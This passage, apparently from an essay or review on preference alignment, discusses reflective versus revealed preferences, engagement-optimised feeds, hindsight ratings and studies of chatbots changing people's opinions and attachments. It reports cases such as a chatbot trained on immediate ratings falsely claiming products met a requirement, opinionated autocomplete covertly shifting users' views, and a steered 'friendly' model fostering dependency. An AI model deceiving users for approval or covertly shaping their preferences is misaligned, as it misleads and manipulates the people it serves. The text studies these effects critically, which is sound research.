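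In the first experiment, the unaltered answers barely moved over the week. Someone who only asked these participants the same questions twice would have concluded that their political attitudes were stable, yet one brief conversation moved some of them across the scale. Strandberg and colleagues prefer the explanation that people work out what they think partly from what they believe they have said. They don't consider this irrational, since a record of people's own answers is normally good evidence of what they think.

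In an earlier Swedish election study, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013), participants detected no more than 22% of the altered replies. But not every experiment has found such large effects. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. Participants there were less confident about altered replies, even ones they hadn't detected, so they may have kept part of their original attitude.

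People who rate AI answers miss substitutions too. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of answers. Four times per person, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had selected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants failed to detect 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors. However, some people's reasons still matched their original choice, and failing to notice a swap doesn't show that someone has come to prefer the other answer.

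False beliefs can influence behaviour for months. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, psychologists falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe it, and they ate fewer egg salad sandwiches soon afterwards and four months later. Avoiding a food that once made you ill is sensible, so these people could easily have endorsed the new preference on reflection.

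Such cases suggest a practical version of Christman's test, which is to tell people how they came to have a preference and see whether they keep it. Strandberg and colleagues explained the deception only after the final ratings, so their results don't show how many people would have kept their attitudes once they knew about it. The test isn't conclusive, since some people might keep a preference out of habit or embarrassment, but it could reveal when people approve of a preference only because they don't know how they came to have it.

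### Does endorsement help a preference last?

If people look after the desires they care about, as Frankfurt thought, endorsed preferences should outlast those they disown. Research by Kenneth DeMarree and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. They ask people what attitude they have toward something and what attitude they would like to have. In 2014 they reported that people with a larger gap between the two felt more torn about the subject. In 2017 they reported that wanting a different attitude affected how people processed information and behaved. For example, someone who wishes she liked exercise more might pay closer attention to an article about its pleasures.

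This makes it plausible that an unwanted attitude is under some pressure to change, but it doesn't show that the attitude does change. Participants' guilt in Devine's study suggests that it often doesn't. To find out, researchers would have to measure people's actual and desired attitudes, then measure both again later to see which had changed. People can also bring the two into line by ceasing to want a different attitude. After enough failed resolutions, the woman may decide that talking to the companion every night suits her after all.

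A correlation between endorsement and stability wouldn't show that endorsement makes preferences last, since people may come to approve of preferences because they have had them for a long time. To test the idea, an experiment would have to change how much people endorse a preference without changing anything else about it. The Lund experiments came fairly close by asking only half the participants for reasons, but the overall difference between the two groups was too small to be convincing. For now, the idea is reasonable but not well supported.

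### Approval before and after a transformation

When a change affects what a person cares about, she may judge it differently before and after. Edna Ullmann-Margalit's "Big Decisions" (2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends who had them. He had a child, became boring and was happy with the result, though his earlier self would have disapproved of it.

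L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why such a person can't easily solve the problem by thinking harder beforehand. Some experiences teach people what something is like in a way nothing else can, and some also change their deepest preferences. Becoming a parent may do both. Before the change, the person can't tell how they would value the new life, and afterwards they value it with preferences that the change gave them. Paul suggests that they might choose by asking instead whether they want to discover who they would become. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises the related difficulty that it is unclear what aligning a system with a person means once their preferences change.

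If a change in preferences were judged only by whether the person approved of it beforehand, it wouldn't matter that people are often glad to have outgrown their younger selves. A man who had come to like opera by fifty would still be held to the contempt he felt for it as a teenager. Approval afterwards is not enough either, because Beth would approve of her brainwashing, and so would the altruists whom Carlsmith's imaginary novel turns into contented egoists.

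Later approval is still evidence, but its value depends on how easily the person could have disapproved. Suppose we are unsure whether the woman changed for good reasons or because someone manipulated her, and she then tells us that she approves of the change. By the ordinary rules of probability,

odds of good reasons after hearing this = odds before × P(approves | good reasons) / P(approves | manipulation).

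If 90% of people approve of a change in their preferences when it happened for good reasons, and only 30% approve when it came from manipulation, then a person's approval triples the odds that her change happened for good reasons. Her approval is not evidence either way if manipulation also gets 90% of people to approve. These percentages are invented, but the experiments on choice blindness give some reason to worry that approval is easy to produce.

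It is often more useful to ask whether she approved of the way the change would happen, which is a preference-change preference. The reluctant father knew that children change people and went ahead, whereas Beth never had the chance to refuse. People can accept a process without being able to predict its result, as students do when they enrol on a course that may change their politics. They may have misunderstood the process, and their new preferences may not be better, but asking whether they accepted it gives weight to their earlier judgement without ruling out every change their earlier tastes would have opposed.

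Asking beforehand is only possible if there is a recognisable moment of decision. Ullmann-Margalit observed that people often drift into large changes through small steps, without ever facing the whole choice. The woman never decided to replace her friends with a companion app, but gradually did so by staying in one evening after another. If nobody asks her until the change is complete, she will have to judge it with the preferences she has drifted into. She could judge it better if someone asked her earlier, while her friends were still calling.

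## Which layer an AI system learns from

Asking the woman early would help only if the app learned from her answer. Most systems instead learn from data their developers can collect easily, such as how long people stay and which of two replies a rater picks. These signals mostly reflect first-order preferences, and only at one moment.

### What each signal can carry

| Signal | Example | What it can carry |
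|---|---|---|
| Clicks and time spent | She opens the app at eleven and stays until one | The first-order preference she acted on, mixed with habit and poor self-control |
| Thumbs-up | She likes a reply as she reads it | A first-order preference about that reply, at that moment |
| Pairwise ratings | A rater picks the better of two replies | The same, but often from a paid stranger |
| Written instructions | She tells the app to stop chatting at half past eleven | Any preference she can put into words, including one about her own wants |
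| Delayed ratings | On Sunday she rates the week's conversations | A judgement informed by what happened next, which is reflective only if she thinks about it |

We can't tell from a single entry in the table that a preference has settled. A year of logs could help, especially if it covered a break like her two weeks abroad. But a developer who trains a system to predict whether she will stay another ten minutes doesn't need to know whether her preference would last through such a break.

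Recommender systems choose what to show each user. Franklin and colleagues report that companies have largely abandoned those that rely on people's ratings, because they predict behaviour less well. That is a poor reason if the aim is to serve users, since it assumes that behaviour is the right target. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, gives the more practical reason that platforms struggle to get enough good data on signals other than engagement. It also reports that these signals have a lot of unused potential.

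Some kinds of engagement are also much better evidence than others of what people value. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared how 715 American users of X ranked 19 basic values with the values in the posts they engaged with, and found these correlations.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
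| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly repost things that fit their values, but they often reply to argue. X still gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This may help explain why the posts that the feed promoted from accounts people followed tended to express values they ranked lower (−0.15), even though the accounts themselves matched their values fairly well (0.30). The evidence for this explanation is thin, because it rests on 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and the researchers didn't test whether giving replies less weight would improve the feed.

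### Two selves sharing one feed

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a feed whose user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. It introduces the model with the example of a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of crisps that a guest has emptied. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

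In the model, the user sees one item after another. While her reflective self is interested, each item is worth *v* to it on average, and after each item it stays interested with probability *q*. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. Time away from the feed is always worth *W* per item. After each item, her impulsive self wants another with probability *p*, and she then stays even if her reflective self would rather leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

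They also assume that the reflective self knows how sessions usually go, and opens the app only if a visit is worthwhile on average. The items all come from the same pool, and watching them doesn't change what either self wants. The company sincerely wants to benefit the user, but it can observe only how long she stays. On these assumptions,

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p).

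The first term in each line covers the items she watches while she is still interested. The second covers those she watches after she would rather have stopped, each of which makes her worse off by *W*.

For illustration, suppose that *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, so she stays interested for ten items on average. The company then tests feeds that differ only in moreishness.

| Moreishness (p) | Items she wants | Items after that | Session length | Value to her |
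|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | – | – | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

If the company keeps the version with the longest sessions, it will choose the fourth, which is worth nothing to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when the company can change only moreishness. As the app becomes more moreish, sessions get longer until its value to her reaches zero. If the company goes any further, she quits abruptly, and it has no warning because its figures had been improving.

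The company can't solve this by treating long sessions as a bad sign. If the feed had no moreishness but held her interest for 15 items instead of ten, sessions would be just as long as in the fourth version, and worth 7.5 to her. Moreish content can also be better. If *v* rose by 0.04 with every 0.1 of moreishness, the value to her would rise from 5 to 6 as moreishness reached 0.5, then fall to zero as it increased further.

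The model shows that good intentions aren't enough if a company learns only from engagement, but it covers only some of the woman's problem. In the model, her reflective self's preference is between the feed and other uses of her time, which makes it a first-order preference. The model doesn't represent her wish to crave the companion less, or a craving that grows with use. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are her real ones.

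### Behaviour can't show which choices are mistakes

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show. They describe a person by two things. One is a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants by assigning a number to each step she might take. The other is a "planner" *P*, which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and lapses. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π, where

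P(R) = π.

The observer wants to infer *R* from π, but for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly the same behaviour. Here are four descriptions of the woman.

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| The opposite of what she does | Perfectly backwards, always choosing what she wants least |
| Nothing in particular | She would behave this way whatever she wanted |
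| To talk two evenings a week | Sensibly by day, and badly when she is lonely and tired |

All four fit her behaviour equally well. Neither more data nor experiments on her would help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with this sort of problem, makes things worse here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. The first three descriptions need little more than a record of her behaviour, but the fourth must also specify how much loneliness and tiredness affect her, and when. Simplicity also can't rule out an exact reversal of the fourth description, in which she wants the opposite and her planner is reversed to match.

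The proof requires a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. This seems a mild condition. The claim that sensible descriptions are more complex is less secure, and the authors call it a conjecture. They support it partly by pointing out how much detail an account of human bias needs. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a person would have to get all such details right.

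An observer therefore needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People make these assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree on them. Developers make them too, sometimes without noticing. A developer who treats every click as a preference assumes that people make no mistakes. The Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use allows for mistakes, but treats them as random, with large ones less likely than small ones. If staying up late is a mistake, the woman makes it every night for the same reasons, so a system that expected only random mistakes would conclude that she strongly prefers to stay up.

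We still have to make assumptions if we ask a person what she wants, because her answer is also behaviour. To learn from it, we have to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. This is much easier to believe than that she never makes mistakes.

### Feeds ranked by what people say they want

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based feed would have shown the user, and the other was the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Users said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

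Users liked the engagement feed's tweets only slightly better overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) and liked its political tweets less (by 0.18), even though Twitter's own experiments had found that this feed kept people on the site longer. Its tweets also expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24).

The researchers then simulated a third feed from the ten tweets that each person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Tweets attacking the user's opponents were about as common as before. People may well endorse their political dislikes, so ranking by stated preferences won't necessarily produce a more tolerant feed. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own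 side. The simulation chose from only about twenty tweets per person, and nobody used the resulting feed, so it can't show how people would respond to one over time.

Researchers can get closer to second-order preferences by asking people what they would ideally want. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked 898 people how much they would "actually" want to read various news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to train algorithms that recommended an article to each of 6,488 new people. The algorithm trained on ideal preferences was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the one trained on actual preferences was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal. The results below, with ratings out of 7, are for the 2,504 people to whom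 the two algorithms would have recommended different articles.

| | Actual | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

A company that looked only at clicks would choose the actual version, while one that asked people whether they were better off would choose the ideal version. This is good evidence that the two kinds of preference differ and that an algorithm can learn both. It is weaker evidence that people really were better off, because they answered right after reading a single article and may have felt they ought to value financial advice. Everyone also had to read the article even if they hadn't chosen it, while on a real site many would scroll past it.

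People can also say what they would "ideally" want without thinking carefully. The woman could say in two seconds that she would ideally talk to the companion less. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) uses a broader signal, re-ranking posts from people's own X feeds to match their answers to a questionnaire about basic values. Since basic values change slowly in adulthood, the questionnaire may come closer to stabilised preferences than ratings of single posts do, though it can't show whether a person would endorse those values on reflection.

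People can also describe the feed they want in their own words, but they often leave out things that matter to them. Someone who asks for funny posts may not have considered how much sarcasm she wants. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people write a description of their ideal feed, which the researchers used to select and rank real Bluesky posts. A language model then interviewed some of the participants about what the feed was for, which topics it should cover and which kinds of post they would find useful or annoying. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the one based on their first description, and 23% had no preference. Participants who received similar guidance without the interview split almost evenly between their first and second feeds.

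The interview seems to have helped people work out what they wanted as well as express it. That makes the result a little more reflective than their first description, but the interviewer's questions may also have shaped it.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) had 20 young adults build a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants were more satisfied with their feeds than with one designed to maximise engagement, and their feeds used more reliable sources. Their choices may partly reflect what they thought someone else ought to read. The researchers excluded people whose own behaviour matched what they said they wanted, so the study can't show how common the mismatch is.

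These studies involve simulations, single recommendations or brief comparisons. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a much longer field experiment, which used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. However, expert judges chose its new ranking algorithms for their potential social benefits, not for how well they matched what each user asked for. An experiment of that size with feeds based on users' own requests could show whether people keep using a feed they approve of, and whether they still approve of it six months later.

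### Ratings given later

Someone who rates advice before acting on it has to guess how well it will turn out, and the advice may influence the guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of RLHF that collects the rating after the rater has seen a simulated outcome. In training, a language model took the place of human raters. It played the customer of a shopping chatbot, decided what to buy, learned something about how the purchase had turned out and then rated the chatbot.

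In an experiment with 200 people, the researchers compared this chatbot with one trained on immediate ratings. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from the chatbot. They rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers found out whether the product met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
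|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Objective score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The objective score was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and between 0 and 1 for a suitable product, depending on how close it was to the cheapest suitable option. The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one led people to many more purchases they regretted. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution, while the other correctly said that none did.

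This is strong evidence that hindsight helps when people are wrong about facts, much as telling Fred which box holds the diamond would help him. But the researchers gave participants their requirements, so participants didn't have to decide whether an 8K television was worth wanting. Hindsight is also less reliable when the outcome changes the person's standards, as becoming a parent can.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected delayed ratings from eight people using chatbots in daily life. For two weeks, a browser extension asked them to rate certain conversations straight away, and again when they opened an email that seemed related, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. They rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

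Participants changed their trust ratings in 40 of the 71 conversations, and lowered them in 32. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy a chatbot had described, then learned that her employer had repealed it. Another raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject.

Only trust, of the five qualities, showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and it wouldn't have passed a standard correction for testing five at once. Some ratings would also have changed without any reflection, as they did among Ghafouri and colleagues' raters. A comparison group that rated the conversations again after a few minutes would help to separate the effect of reflection from noise. The study shows that researchers can collect delayed ratings in ordinary life, but it doesn't yet show that these ratings are a better guide to what people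 want.

### When people misjudge what drives their choices

Asking people about their preferences is less useful if they don't know what their choices depend on. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help with. The emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the importance of the sender and whether they were routine. Afterwards, participants ranked these four factors by how much each had mattered.

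Participants ranked urgency first, but on average it had no effect on their choices (a correlation of about 0). Effort had the largest effect (0.60). The researchers then used simple rules to predict the 750 choices. A rule that weighted the factors as participants had ranked them was right 57.7% of the time. A rule that weighted all four equally was right 58.9% of the time, and one based on participants' choices was right 61.3% of the time.

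The mistake was smaller than it sounds. Effort came a close second in the rankings, with an average position of 2.18 against 2.06 for urgency. Urgency may also have had opposing effects that cancelled out. Participants seemed keener on help with routine urgent emails than with unusual ones, although this pattern could be chance. The rule based on choices was only 3.6 percentage points more accurate than the one based on rankings.

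More importantly, choosing between two imaginary emails is also a way of stating a preference. The study therefore compares what people say about which email they want help with and what they say about why. People can correctly say which email they want help with but be wrong about the reason. Some participants in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study made a similar mistake. This suggests asking people about particular cases and treating their general explanations with more caution. The feed interviews support this, since people's first descriptions improved after they were asked about specific kinds of post.

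### Writing the reflective standard down

A developer can also state which layer it wants a model to serve. Anthropic did this in the constitution it uses to train its Claude models, published in January 2026. Under the constitution, relying on the model is acceptable if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann think unavoidable, but it has the advantage that anyone can read it and object.

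A companion that followed the standard couldn't treat the woman's nightly logins as proof that her reliance was fine, or assume that all reliance was bad, since she might endorse two evenings a week. But it would still have to guess what she would endorse from what she types at midnight, and if her conclusion depends on which argument she hears first, there may be no single answer to guess. It could ask her instead, perhaps at a calmer hour, but the way it asked might affect what she concluded.

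## Which layers AI systems have been shown to change

If the way a companion app asks the woman about her evenings can affect her answer, it matters how easily AI systems change people's preferences, and which ones they change. Researchers have tested this by having people talk to chatbots or write with an AI assistant, for periods from a few minutes to a month. They have good evidence of changes in people's immediate wants and in their opinions about particular policies. The evidence of lasting changes in moral judgement is weaker, and some layers have hardly been studied.

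### A month with a friendly chatbot

Psychologists distinguish wanting something, which is the drive to seek it, from liking it, which is the pleasure of having it. People mostly want what they like, but someone with an addiction may keep craving a drug they enjoy less and less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot that tries to befriend people can similarly separate wanting from liking.

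They made five versions of one language model, Llama 3.1 70B, that differed in how much they behaved like a friend. To do this, they found a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that corresponds to seeking a relationship, and added a chosen amount of it:

h′ = h + λv.

Here h is the model's ordinary activations at one stage of processing, v is the direction, and λ is the dose, which ran from −1 to 1. At high doses the model joked, confided in the user and claimed to have feelings, while at negative doses it was cold and formal. Adjusting the dose gave the researchers finer control than written instructions would have, and users couldn't easily undo the effect by asking the model to behave differently.

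The main trial enrolled 2,028 adults, a sample representative of the UK population. Every weekday for four weeks, they talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned both the version and the topic, which was either personal matters or British politics. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions about a month later.

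The table compares the friendly versions (positive doses) with the cold ones (negative doses) in the four-week trial. All measures use a scale from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Friendly minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | 11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | 4 |
| How helpful it was, on average | 0.2 (could be chance) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over, on average | 6.0 |
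| Intention to seek AI companionship in future, after four weeks | 5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool, on average | 14.5 |

A developer who compared the versions after one session would have overestimated the friendly versions' later lead in engagement nearly threefold. The lead shrank partly because the friendly versions became slightly less engaging, by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from the cold versions, which became more engaging by 0.19 points per session.

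The main measure of wanting was how strongly people agreed that they felt sad their conversations were finished for the week. Agreement rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster at higher doses. However, the rise came mainly from the final week, when participants were about to lose the model for good. Some may have been reacting to the final goodbye rather than developing a stronger craving.

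People's intentions are better evidence of wanting. Participants who had talked to a friendly version of the AI were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, even after the researchers controlled for their initial intentions. Among people who had only one conversation, the difference was 1.3 points, which could have been chance. This suggests that repetition matters, though the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the longer or shorter trial.

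The evidence from people's behaviour was less clear. At the end, 44% chose to spend some extra time saying goodbye to the model. People were twice as likely to do so after a month as after one conversation, but the friendly versions as a group didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

Kirk and colleagues also looked at each person's ratings over time. For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the friendly version also discussed personal matters. These estimates use sadness at parting as the measure of wanting, so the problem with the final week also applies to them.

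The friendly versions improved people's mood slightly more in the moment, but a month with them made no detectable difference to loneliness, anxiety or general wellbeing. So the trial is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can change first-order wants and attachments without making people better off. The researchers took their last measurements while participants still had the model, so the trial doesn't show whether the new wants are stable. To test that, they would have had to ask again after participants had spent some time without it.

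### Opinions that move while people write

An AI system can also change people's opinions on a subject without seeming to discuss it with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

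Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two larger experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. While some of them typed, an AI assistant suggested phrases that favoured testing. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the pro-testing position than those of people who wrote without help. Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, which had a weaker effect.

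The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. Because they chose to reject the suggestions, they weren't a random sample, but the result suggests that people can reject an assistant's text and still move toward the opinion it expresses.

The second experiment measured 1,097 participants' opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its position, while the opinions of those who wrote without it did not. Neither warning some participants about the bias beforehand nor telling others about it straight after they had written reduced the shift.

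The explanation afterwards gave people a chance to disown their new opinions, as in the test that the choice blindness experiments suggested. People kept those opinions, but this isn't good evidence that they endorsed the influence, because most denied that the assistant had affected their thinking and so may have seen nothing to correct. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced." A fairer test would show each person the opinion they held weeks earlier and ask whether they wanted to keep that one or the new one.

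It isn't clear why writing with the assistant changes people's opinions more than reading its arguments. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people who write with AI search their own memories less for ideas and spend more time judging and developing the ideas it presents. If so, the assistant may influence them mainly by determining what they think about. They may also infer their opinions from what they have just written. Williams-Ceci's experiments weren't designed to separate such explanations, and they measured only short-term effects.

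### Would people have changed their minds anyway?

Williams-Ceci and colleagues built the bias into their assistant. People may also change their minds after talking to an ordinary chatbot because they have learned something, and that change might survive careful thought. To distinguish such changes from those caused by bias, researchers need some idea of what people would think after considering an issue properly.

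The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to show what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens and give them briefing materials checked for balance. Participants then discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and take the same poll again.

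This is a practical, group version of the procedure philosophers use to define reflective preferences. It replaces an imagined improved self with real people who have read and argued about the subject. The organisers still choose the conditions, because they select the experts and write the briefings.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. One proposed that the government give every adult $1,000 a month, and another that chatbots be as humanlike as possible. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and had each talk to one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They assigned three-quarters of the participants to discuss a group of these proposals and the rest to discuss travel. They did not instruct the models to persuade anyone.

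The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed. On a scale from 0 to 10, the typical answer moved by 0.94 points on political questions and 1.30 points on questions about chatbots. Some of that movement is ordinary variation in how people answer the same question twice, but the policy conversations changed opinions more than conversations about travel did.

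Proposals that gained support in the conversations tended to be the ones that had gained support in the deliberative polls, on both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). People who talked about travel showed no sign of this pattern, so merely using a chatbot doesn't explain it.

That is encouraging, but it compares average changes, and two groups can have the same average change for very different reasons. Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8. Deliberation makes the two opponents less hostile, and the ratings become 5, 5, 6 and 8. If the four had instead talked to a chatbot that agrees with everyone but is better at encouraging supporters, the ratings would have become 2, 4, 8 and 10. The average rises from 5 to 6 either way, but the ratings end up closer together after deliberation and further apart after the chatbot.

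The real results show a little of this pattern. In the deliberative polls, people's answers became less spread out, with the standard deviation falling by 0.13 points. In the chatbot conversations, it rose by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. The increase wasn't clearly larger than among people who discussed travel (p = 0.07), so we can't conclude that the models polarised anyone. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed in the conversations.

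Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may be more inclined than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear, though they didn't test this. Participants in a deliberative poll also spend much longer on the issues and have to listen to each other. A useful next experiment would test whether opinions converge when a chatbot presents the views of people who disagree with the user.

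Participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other five models on most qualities, but the six models did not differ reliably in how they changed people's views. Disliking a chatbot's manner may therefore offer little protection against its influence.

The study measured attitudes to policies, which are first-order preferences about what governments and companies should do. It compared changes in these attitudes with a reasonable standard for reflective preferences, but only at the group level and only immediately after the conversation. It therefore doesn't show whether a particular person who changed her mind would have done so in a deliberative poll, or whether she still held the new view a week later.

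### Five minutes on a moral question

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, followed people for longer. They had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The scenarios included a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler because the student fell asleep in class.

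Participants rated each scenario, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the scenario again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the participant's rating without revealing in which direction. In the other four, a control chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the scenarios again.

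These were the average ratings. The first row covers the 26 people who had given a rating low enough that the chatbot could argue for a stricter one.

| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter judgement | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient judgement | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control scenarios | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

A problem with the design weakens this apparently strong evidence of lasting persuasion. The chatbot argued for a lower rating if the first was above 5 and a higher one if it was below 5. It therefore almost always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move even without persuasion.

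Suppose a student would usually rate two scenarios 6 and 4, but happens to give them 8 and 2 the first time. Two weeks later she is likely to be back near 6 and 4 through regression to the mean, even if nobody has tried to persuade her. If she had discussed both scenarios with the persuasive chatbot, the chatbot would seem to have succeeded twice. If they had been control scenarios, their average would have been 5 both times, and she would seem not to have changed. The kidney study found that moral judgements do vary in this way, with people departing from their usual answers without anyone arguing with them.

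Teng and colleagues' overall measure of persuasion has the same weakness. For scenarios that the persuasive chatbot discussed, a change in the direction it was pushing counts as positive. For control scenarios, any rise counts as positive and any fall as negative, so the two can cancel out. In both cases they divide the change by the first rating. The student's average would be

persuasive chatbot: (2/8 + 2/2) / 2 ≈ 0.63

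control: (−2/8 + 2/2) / 2 ≈ 0.38.

The measure would suggest that the chatbot had influenced her, although in this example it had no effect.

The paper's supplement partly answers this objection. It splits the control scenarios by whether their first rating was above or below 5, and compares each group with the scenarios the chatbot had pushed in the matching direction. Immediately after the conversations, ratings had changed only for the scenarios the persuasive chatbot discussed. The difference from the matching controls was clear for stricter judgements (p = 0.008) and only just significant for more lenient ones (p = 0.045). Simple regression to the mean therefore doesn't explain the immediate effect.

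The effect might also come from spending more time thinking about the scenario. Participants thought about it for five minutes in one condition and about something like pets for five minutes in the other. Reconsidering a hasty rating might bring it closer to someone's usual view, whichever way the chatbot argued. A control chatbot that discussed the same scenario without taking a side would show how much of the effect came from persuasion.

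Data in the supplement make the two-week result less certain. By two weeks, ratings of the control scenarios that had started high had also fallen (p = 0.005), which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean. Ratings of those that had started low had drifted upwards. They argue that the persuasion lasted, since the ratings it had lowered stayed down, but regression alone could also have lowered those ratings by then. They do not report the important test, which is whether ratings of the scenarios the chatbot discussed changed more, from first to last, than those of the matching controls.

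The paper also says that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the ratings at the end didn't differ significantly from those straight after the conversations. So the experiment gives fairly good evidence that the conversations changed moral judgements for a few minutes, but it doesn't settle whether the change lasted.

It also doesn't show that AI influence lasts longer than influence from other people. Teng and colleagues suggest it might, citing the experiment in which group opinion changed people's ratings of faces for no more than three days. But participants in that experiment saw only an average rating, whereas the chatbot gave people reasons, so a fair comparison would have a human make the same arguments for five minutes.

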